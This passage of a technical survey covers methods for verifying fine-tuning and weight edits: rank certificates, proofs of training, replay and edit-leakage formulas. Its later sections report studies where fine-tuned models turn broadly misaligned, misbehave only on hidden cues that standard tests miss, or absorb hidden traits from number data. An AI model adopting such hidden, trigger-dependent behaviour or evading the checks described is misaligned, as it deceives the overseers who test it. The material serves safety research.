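- Sparse: at most k entries of Δ are not zero.
- Norm-bounded: the square root of the sum of Δ's squared entries is at most ε.

A matrix has rank at most r exactly when it is the sum of r products, each of a column and a row. The prover commits to these columns and rows, and the checker tests the sum at one random point. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the chance of accepting a rank that is too high is below 1 in 2²⁴³. For the sparse class, the checker multiplies each entry by a random number and adds up the results, so an undeclared change almost certainly alters the total. The norm check adds up the entries with random signs, which tends to give a large total if the difference is large.

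The largest model that Shang and colleagues certified was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The proof was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weight difference itself. A 32-byte hash would have been smaller, but it could not have distinguished a rank-8 update from any other change. When the researchers lowered the permitted rank to 4, the check rejected all 48 matrices that LoRA had changed. The prototype simulates part of its cryptography, so the times are only a rough guide to how long a finished system would take.

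The norm check has a more serious problem. With Shang and colleagues' 40 random totals and 0.5% error rate, their formula accepts any total up to 4.4ε. If a difference is 1.5 times too large, a single total has only about a 1 in 300 chance of exceeding that limit, so 40 totals should catch it about 13% of the time, but they report catching it 99.6% of the time. Their proof also treats an upper limit on a probability as a lower one. Until somebody resolves this, a checker should not rely on the norm certificate.

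The GPT-2 test also shows how much depends on the limits the checker sets. The policy allowed layers outside the LoRA update to move by up to 3.0, and they moved by 0.3 to 2.9. LoRA normally freezes these layers, so a checker would want to know why they moved at all, but the certificate shows only that they stayed within the limit.

Shang and colleagues also prove that, for changes without any such structure, a proof of this kind must grow in proportion to the number of weights, at least if the guarantee must hold against a prover with unlimited computing power. A checker who already has both checkpoints can subtract them and calculate the rank directly, so these certificates are mainly useful to outsiders who don't have both.

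### What full proofs of training cost

A full proof of training has to cover every prediction, every gradient (the direction in which to move each weight) and every update. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), does this for ordinary neural networks, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) does it for LoRA updates to language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs, achieved partly by replacing some functions with approximations that raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

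Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step for a large language model. Their system instead proves the finished model's score on test data. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the data, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the model users get.

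| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA*, 3 billion weights | One LoRA step on one example | 122 seconds, plus 156 for commitments |
| *VeriLoRA*, 13 billion weights | One LoRA step on one example | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
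| Liang and colleagues, 13 billion weights | Main operations in scoring a 512-token text | 131 seconds |

Proving a single pass through 3,000 conversations, one at a time, would take about 28 days on one GPU at *VeriLoRA*'s speed for the 13-billion-weight model. Repeating the fine-tune would probably take a few hours at most. Checking the proof is much faster than producing it, at under four seconds per step, so a proof might be worth the extra computation if many outsiders needed to verify the same run without seeing the weights. Replay is the better choice for a company checking its own agent's work.

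Exact repetition on matching hardware is already in use. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes a setting for this in the company's training software and recommends it for tracing faults and testing new versions. DeepSeek made the entire training system for its V4 model repeatable in this way, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Donaghy and colleagues have released their model with the tools to replay any step. SciCheck, CertiSum and the zero-knowledge systems are research prototypes.

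### What a valid proof leaves open

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can pass every one of them and still behave badly. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates limit how the weights change but not what the model does. In principle, a limit on the weights also limits the outputs, but the outputs may change much less than that limit allows. The flattery fine-tune could have exactly the declared rank, come from the declared conversations and still make the model respond coldly to people in distress. Harmless-looking data can also have harmful effects, even when the agent has declared all of it.

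Replay also reproduces honest mistakes. If the agent's script shuffles the data incorrectly, the checker's copy will do the same and the hashes will match. A lucky result will reappear too, because exact replay uses the same random seed, and testing for luck would require changing it. Replay doesn't reveal how many variants the agent tried first, either. SciCheck, for instance, records every run that a trainer submits for checking, but trainers can run any number of experiments beforehand without recording them.

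A successful replay of the whole run rules out undeclared data and undeclared steps. How useful this is depends on whether anyone can examine what the agent declared. A person can read a few thousand conversations, and replay gives the checker good reason to believe that only those conversations shaped the update, but nobody can read 400 billion tokens. Even knowing all of the training data does not reveal what a model learned from it, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that an audit lets people be certain which biases may be present in a model.

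Replay also helps the company trace the cause of a side effect found in testing. The company can remove some of the conversations, repeat the run and see whether the side effect disappears. Because it can reproduce the original result exactly, it knows that neither a different machine nor a hidden step caused the change.

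## Experiments on direct edits to a model's weights

When an agent changes a single fact by editing a model's weights directly, a short formula shows how the edit disturbs other facts in the same layer.

### One matrix as a store of facts

If a model still gives FC Barcelona as Lionel Messi's club, an agent could correct this by finding the matrix that supplies the answer and changing its entries so that the model outputs "Inter Miami".

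Each layer of a transformer contains a block with two matrices and a non-linear step between them. The first matrix and the non-linear step turn the model's internal state into a list of numbers, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies k, and the model adds the result, v = Wk, to its internal state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W as a store in which the key k represents the subject of a sentence and the value v carries what the model has learned about that subject. To test this, they scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, then restored the model's internal results one at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring the output of these blocks in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points. Restoring the output of the attention blocks, which carry information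 between tokens, raised it by 1.6 points.

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Ŵ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column into a row.
- k\* is the key for "Lionel Messi", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
- v\* is the new value. A program searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Inter Miami" when it replaces the block's output, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Lionel Messi is a".
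- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. It records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys.

The update is one column multiplied by one row, so it has the same form as a LoRA update of rank one.

### How an edit leaks into other facts

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, as intended. For any other key k, subtracting the old output from the new one leaves

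Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The output for k therefore moves in the same direction as the output for Messi, scaled by the fraction on the right, which is the leak. The leak is zero only when k\*ᵀC⁻¹k is zero, which the method does not guarantee.

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and the two keys have equal length. The leak is then k\*ᵀk / k\*ᵀk\*, the cosine similarity of the keys. If that similarity is 0.3, 30% of the edit reaches the other fact, even if that fact has nothing to do with football. The model may still answer correctly, because the right answer may still score highest after the later layers, but its margin over the alternatives may be smaller.

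A realistic C changes the size of the leak. Suppose the two keys share one direction, which accounts for 0.3 of each key's squared length, and the remaining 0.7 lies in a direction absent from the other key. If Wikipedia keys have, on average, ten times as much squared length in the shared direction as in each of the others, C⁻¹ divides that direction's contribution by ten and the leak falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. If they have a tenth as much, the leak rises to 3 / 3.7, or about 81%. ROME uses the matrix that gives v\* for k\* while disturbing the sampled Wikipedia keys least in total, so it can disturb facts unlike anything in the sample much more.

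For an edit to one matrix, a checker can run the original model on any prompt up to the edited layer, read off the matrix's input k and multiply it by the weight difference. The result is the exact change in the matrix's output for that prompt. Since this doesn't require generating an answer, the checker can rank a large pool of prompts and run the compute-heavy tests on those with the largest changes.

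### Protecting chosen keys

MEMIT, which the same group developed later in 2022, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It balances the error on the new facts against the disturbance to sampled keys, so some leakage remains. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead forbid any disturbance to the sampled keys. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and find the directions that none of those keys uses, known as the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of any vector that lies in those directions and deletes the rest. The update takes the form ΔP, and because PK₀ = 0,

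(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Every protected key keeps its old output, however large the update is. For a single edit, AlphaEdit's solution moves the output for another key k by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀPk) / (1 + k\*ᵀPk\*)

The 1 comes from a penalty on large updates. For a protected key, Pk is zero, so the leak is also zero. For an unprotected key, the leak may not be zero, and the projection can even increase it. In the example with a shared direction, protecting that direction removes the leak. If the sample instead covers only the direction unique to Messi's key, the edit has to use the shared direction, and the output for the other fact moves exactly as far as the output for Messi.

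The protection is also approximate in practice, because real data almost never leave a direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01.

### Scoring an edit

Most experiments report three scores. Meng and colleagues defined the usual versions for CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 deliberately false facts that an editor tries to insert:

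- Success: the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Paraphrase: the same share for reworded prompts.
- Locality: the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is correct, where the old answer still has the higher probability.

For the Messi edit, the locality prompts would ask about other Barcelona players. Papers also call these scores efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

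Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME to edit GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. ROME scored 100% on success and 96.4% on paraphrase, and its locality score was 75.4%, against 78.1% for the unedited model. Fine-tuning a single layer also had 100% success, but locality fell to 40.4%. When Pierre Curie's field was changed from physics to medicine, two other editing methods also caused the model to describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist in generated text, but ROME did not.

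Keeping edits local is harder with 2,000 of them in the same model. Fang and colleagues report that Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, reached 98.9% success on the edits and 94.2% on paraphrases under AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% under MEMIT. AlphaEdit's locality score was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. The guarantee for protected keys can hold while this score falls, because locality prompts test facts closely related to the edited ones, and the Wikipedia sample may not cover the keys for those facts.

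### Ripple effects on related facts

Some changes beyond the edited sentence are necessary. If Messi has moved to Miami, the model should also change its answer about the league he plays in, but not about where he was born. RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests both kinds of fact with questions about logical consequences of the edit, chains of two facts, other names for the same subject, and facts that should stay as they were.

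In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied one edit at a time to Llama 3 and undid it before the next. The editing method MEMIT inserted the new fact in 99.8% of cases, but the model correctly answered only 18.6% of questions about the fact's logical consequences. For example, a model could name a new US president and still name the previous president's wife as first lady. Dong and colleagues then used logical rules to find which other facts should change, and edited those too. This raised correct answers about logical consequences to 58.7%, but lowered the success rate for inserting the new fact to 90.0%.

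Part of the low score comes from the benchmark. Its questions rely on intermediate facts from an outside database, and a model may have learned different ones. If an edit changes which university somebody attended, the model can reason correctly about where that person studied and still fail because it places the university in a different city than the database does.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and measured both wanted and unwanted changes. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit caused more of these unwanted changes than ROME (71.2% compared with 65.9%). The 62.5% is not directly comparable with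 Dong and colleagues' 18.6%, because the models differ and the 18.6% covers only logical consequences.

Huang and colleagues also found more unwanted changes when the key of the edited fact was closer to the keys of facts that should stay the same. The leak formula predicts this pattern, but the researchers did not vary the distances, so they present it as a correlation. The pattern helps explain why editors struggle to change the related facts that should change without altering the others, because the size of the leak depends only on the keys, while whether a related fact should change depends on its meaning.

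### Damage that accumulates

Small leaks can also add up over many edits. If 2,500 edits each shift the same fact by 2% of a full edit, in unrelated directions, the total shift is about √2,500 × 2%, or 100% of a full edit. If the shifts all point the same way, the total is 50 times a full edit.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated Fang and colleagues' experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 2,000 edits, their success, paraphrase and locality scores closely matched the originals. By 5,000 edits, all four models they tested with that many edits had broken down. The table gives CounterFact scores for two of them.

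| Edits | Llama 3 success | Llama 3 locality | GPT-J success | GPT-J locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

The locality score depends only on which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, so a model that had lost all of the relevant knowledge would score about 50% by chance. A score of 49.5% therefore does not mean that half of the neighbouring facts survived. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

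The damage to Llama 3 went far beyond neighbouring facts. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones stayed stable up to about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply. None of the edits concerned refusals, and CounterFact's locality prompts would not have revealed this change.

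An editor that works on one architecture may also fail on another. On Gemma 2, a Google model, AlphaEdit reached 45.3% success while locality fell from 86.1% to 55.2%, so the edits often failed and still did damage. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a step in Gemma that rescales the block's output, because AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the model adds this output unaltered.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, examined a different kind of edit, meant to stop a model from reciting passages of its training data. Each unit in a block adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, multiplied by how active the unit is. Their method changes a few of these output vectors to make the next word of the passage less likely. For 634 passages that the model OLMo-7B could recite, they made up to five such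 changes per passage, restored the original weights each time, and measured side effects at three levels:

- In other texts that needed the same words, the edited model got 19.3% of the predictions wrong that it had previously got right.
- In random texts, the probabilities of the next token changed only slightly.
- On three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points.

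A checker who ran only the standard tests would have missed nearly all the damage. An older method, REVS, made about 376 vector changes per passage but caused only 4.1% damage in texts that needed the same words, so the number of changes is a poor predictor of side effects.

Hakimi and colleagues then applied the edits for 100 passages one after another, leaving each in place. After 50, the model's perplexity on ordinary text had risen by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6, and no test score had fallen by more than 2.2 points. After 100, perplexity had risen by 52.9 on average, and accuracy had fallen by about 15 points on two of the three tests. When the same 100 edits were applied in three different orders, the increase in perplexity ranged from 1.5 to 107.7. If an agent proposes edits one at a time, a company therefore cannot approve each one separately and assume that the combination is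 safe. It has to test the model with all the edits in place, and a good result for one order doesn't show that another order is safe.

### Results under realistic generation

Most of these scores are calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to answers that the tester supplies. The text that the model generates for users can be much worse. When Suresh and Hariharan had the edited models write freely, the output was incoherent even at 2,000 edits, where the other scores looked excellent. They suspected the text-generation code and replaced it. This brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published values, but the edited models remained incoherent. They could not tell whether the edits or a remaining software fault caused the incoherence.

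Tests with short answers can also miss edits that fail on longer ones. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often out of order. They scored MEMIT's edits on the answers the models generated. One-word edits worked about as well as in ordinary language models, but success fell much more steeply as the answers got longer. MEMIT had optimised each edit for a completely blank answer, but the models then had to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance. CounterFact could hardly have exposed the problem, since about 98% of its target answers are a single token long for these models.

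The way a model chooses tokens can change which editing method looks better. When OLMo-7B always chose the most probable token, it still recited 14.5% of the passages after Hakimi and colleagues' edits and 12.6% after REVS. With 21 attempts per passage, including random sampling, the figures were 24.5% and 32.0%. A single attempt per prompt is therefore too weak to test a claim that a proposed change stops a model from producing some text.

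### Predicting and limiting side effects

If similar keys cause leaks, a checker might predict an edit's side effects before anyone makes the edit. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called CLaRE. It runs the model on two facts and, for each one, takes the internal state at the last token of the subject's name, from a layer near where the model stores facts. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two states. The researchers call high similarity "entanglement".

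The researchers tested CLaRE on 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact in each pair to edit and one to leave alone, using five editors on three models. The rank correlation between CLaRE's score and how far the untouched fact's output moved ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the model, the editor and the measure of movement. An older method that compares gradients had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 and took 2.7 times as long. Both methods' correlations would probably be lower on random pairs, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, and random pairs would contain fewer extreme cases. For Llama 3, their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations (0.62 to 0.71) than the main results (0.80 to 0.88).

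CLaRE is mainly useful to a checker because it can suggest test prompts that nobody would think of. Baser and colleagues mapped the entanglement among 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a UK citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 others. One cluster contained facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Someone who chose locality prompts by topic would miss most of these connections. But CLaRE does not prevent the damage, and Baser and colleagues have not built its predictions into an editor.

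Huang and colleagues do check edits before making them. Their program plans new values for the edited fact and the related facts that should change with it, and abandons the edit if too many of those values would fail to produce the intended answers. This check does not directly test the facts that should stay the same, which the planning step protects only through penalties.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) presents an editing method of the same name that limits side effects during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer and does not constrain how the probabilities of the other answers change relative to each other. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, normally 85%, and penalises changes in the proportions among the rest. If a model originally gave Barcelona 60%, Paris 20% and Madrid 20%, and the edit raises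 Miami to 85%, KLOD tries to divide the remaining 15% in the same ratio, as 9%, 3% and 3%. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions within the prompt.

Jeong and colleagues inserted 3,000 CounterFact facts into a chat version of Llama 3. They defined locality as the share of the model's original predictions on unrelated prompts that stay the same, which is stricter than Meng and colleagues' definition. Standard fine-tuning of the same matrix preserved 1.9% of these predictions, while KLOD preserved 44.8%. Both methods had success rates above 99%. KLOD's locality fell to 9.2% without the penalty on the other answers' proportions, so that penalty accounts for most of the gain.

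The improvement came with a lower paraphrase score, 47.4% for KLOD against 55.8% for standard fine-tuning. Raising the target probability to almost 100% increased the paraphrase score to 62.4% but cut locality to 19.5%. On zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, KLOD still had a locality score of about 60% after 150,000 edits, twice that of standard fine-tuning. The locality gains are large, but more than half of the tested predictions on CounterFact still changed.

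### What a locality score can certify

A sharp fall in the locality score can refute a claim that an edit preserved the model's other knowledge, but a high score supports that claim only for prompts like those in the test. The choice of prompts can therefore decide the result. The fine-tuning that nearly halved GPT-2 XL's locality score on CounterFact lowered it by just one point on zsRE, from 24.2% to 23.2%. Meng and colleagues explain that zsRE draws its unrelated facts from a very large pool, while the damage mostly affects facts close to the edited one.

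The measured damage from an edit also depends on the scoring rule. AlphaEdit's locality on CounterFact, which measures whether neighbouring facts survive an edit, was 67.9% in Fang and colleagues' test and 15.8% in Jeong and colleagues'. The second test used 3,000 edits instead of 2,000, a chat version of the model, and a different definition of damage. Suppose an edit changes one player's club from Barcelona to Miami, and the model then wrongly places another Barcelona player at Madrid. The CounterFact rule can still record a pass, because it compares only Barcelona with Miami. A rule that requires the original prediction to stay the same records a failure. Park and Jo add that a score based on generated answers also depends on how many of the neighbouring facts the model knew before the edit, so a checker needs the score from before the edit too.

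Published scores also describe an editing method on average, while a company has to decide about one particular edit. CounterFact has ten locality prompts for each fact. Even if those ten were a random sample of the fact's neighbours and the edited model passed all of them, it could still fail on up to 26% of the neighbours under the exact form of the 3/n bound. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 prompts for that one edit. Hakimi and colleagues use three levels of tests and still accept that they cannot show that an edit is local in general.

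## Experiments on fine-tuning with unintended effects

Unlike editing a fact, fine-tuning has no short formula that shows where side effects will appear. Researchers look for them by training a model for one purpose and testing it for something else.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the customer means no harm. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 went from 0.3% to 16.1%. Safety consistently declined more on some subjects, such as malware and fraud, so a short test that left those out could understate the damage. Mixing 250 to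 1,000 safety examples into the training data only lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%.

Later experiments found the same side effect in other models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in two newer open models, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports similar damage in models that process sound. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers the model towards refusing harmful requests. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively modest damage from ordinary data. They argue that the risk depends partly on whether training teaches the model to stop refusing.

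So the flattery fine-tune could weaken refusals even if none of its conversations mentions anything dangerous. The checker should test refusals no matter what the effect claim is about.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much broader side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

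Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired coding requests with secure code. The other, called "educational", kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model misbehave broadly in the original tests. The broad misbehavior therefore came from training the model to give insecure code to users who had not asked for it, rather than from coding practice or insecure code alone.

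The rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the widely quoted figure of 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### How well the result replicates

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also found it after training on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes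 the problem harder to catch by reading the data. Rewarding wrong answers during training also produced the effect.

The result is less reliable in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and tested each with 240 prompts. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their controls under both random seeds. Three more did so under one seed. Smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on other data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent.

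Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They defined a safe checkpoint as one with no statistically significant difference from the control, which does not rule out a change too small to detect. Under adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version.

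Such studies are hard to compare because the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the scoring threshold, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Lost ability can also be counted as misalignment. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found models with similar overall rates but very different kinds of bad behaviour.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

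Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1%, and that correct health advice worked almost as well. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt such results in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The models behaved well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the coding data.

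Mixing good and bad data had a similar result. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good chat answers, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

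Even the educational control now looks less harmless. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on it sometimes misbehaved when the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when test prompts contained cues from the educational requests.

A checker who has the training data can supplement the standard questions with versions that borrow the data's subject, format and system prompt. For the flattery fine-tune, the checker might put questions about medicine or money inside a request for feedback on an essay.

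### Shared features inside the model

To find out why fine-tuning a model on bad code could lead it to give bad medical advice, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the average strength of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 they judged most promising. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

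Ten features had strong effects. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, while weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more probable, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens that character, including its other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

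Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, interprets the change as erosion of earlier safety training. On one malicious answer that Giordani examined closely, the insecure-code model's probabilities resembled those of the base model, which had never had safety training. Giordani also found that the insecure and educational datasets produced different gradients, although their answers were identical. However, erosion alone does not easily explain Wang and colleagues' finding that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice as the ordinary version did.

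More recently, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, questioned how general the shared features are. They extracted the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made its behaviour worse. Rewriting advice data as code, or code data as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

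Li and colleagues could also predict which prompts the model would answer badly after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training data. Prompts closer to the training data later got worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the best layer.

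Both accounts can be partly right. If changing a feature changes a model's behaviour, that is good evidence that the feature matters in that model. But a checker cannot assume that a detector built from one dataset will work on another. Such detectors may still give early warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, before Wang and colleagues' behavioural tests detected anything.

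### Subliminal learning

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the training data contained something visibly wrong. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, it may contain nothing but numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves wolves.
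2. The teacher continues thousands of random number sequences.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about wolves.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In Nief and colleagues' experiments with a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with Qwen's usual system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when the researchers used a ChatGPT system prompt for both training and testing. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire abilities this way, such as counting letters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the one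 its teacher had.

The main control is a student trained the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured whether training shifted the student's activations in the same direction that the prompt had shifted the teacher's. The similarity rose steadily when the student trained on numbers from a teacher with the trait, and stayed near 0.1 when it trained on the control numbers. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred.

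### The one-gradient-step argument

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect transfer when teacher and student begin with the same weights, θ₀. Suppose a small change Δ_T to the teacher's weights gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output on the training prompts changes with each weight at θ₀. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T.

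The student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so the student's step can never point away from the teacher's. It has a positive component in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. If the teacher acquired the trait through a small gradient step, the student's step therefore moves the student towards the trait too, even though the training prompts are unrelated to it.

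A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its number output is a + b and its liking for wolves is a. The teacher's a rises by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. A student trained to match this output with a step size of 0.5 raises both a and b by 0.5. It now matches the teacher's numbers and has gained half of the teacher's increase in liking for wolves. If the student were instead a different model whose number output is b − a, the same training would lower a, and the student would like wolves less.

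The second model shows why the proof needs a shared starting point. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes the same point in terms of J, which is identical for teacher and student only if they start from the same weights. The guarantee also covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that later steps may stop following the teacher's direction once the weights have moved far from θ₀.

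The proof also does not directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because that teacher's weights have not changed. Blank and colleagues show that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. They tested 16 animals, and the preference did not transfer for the four that the vector could not make the model prefer.

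### When the transfer weakens or disappears

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. With Qwen's usual system prompt and a LoRA rank of 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, but the figure was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, removed the effect. When the researchers tested the same rank-32 student without a system prompt, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by other researchers, who mostly removed the transfer by excluding the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree.

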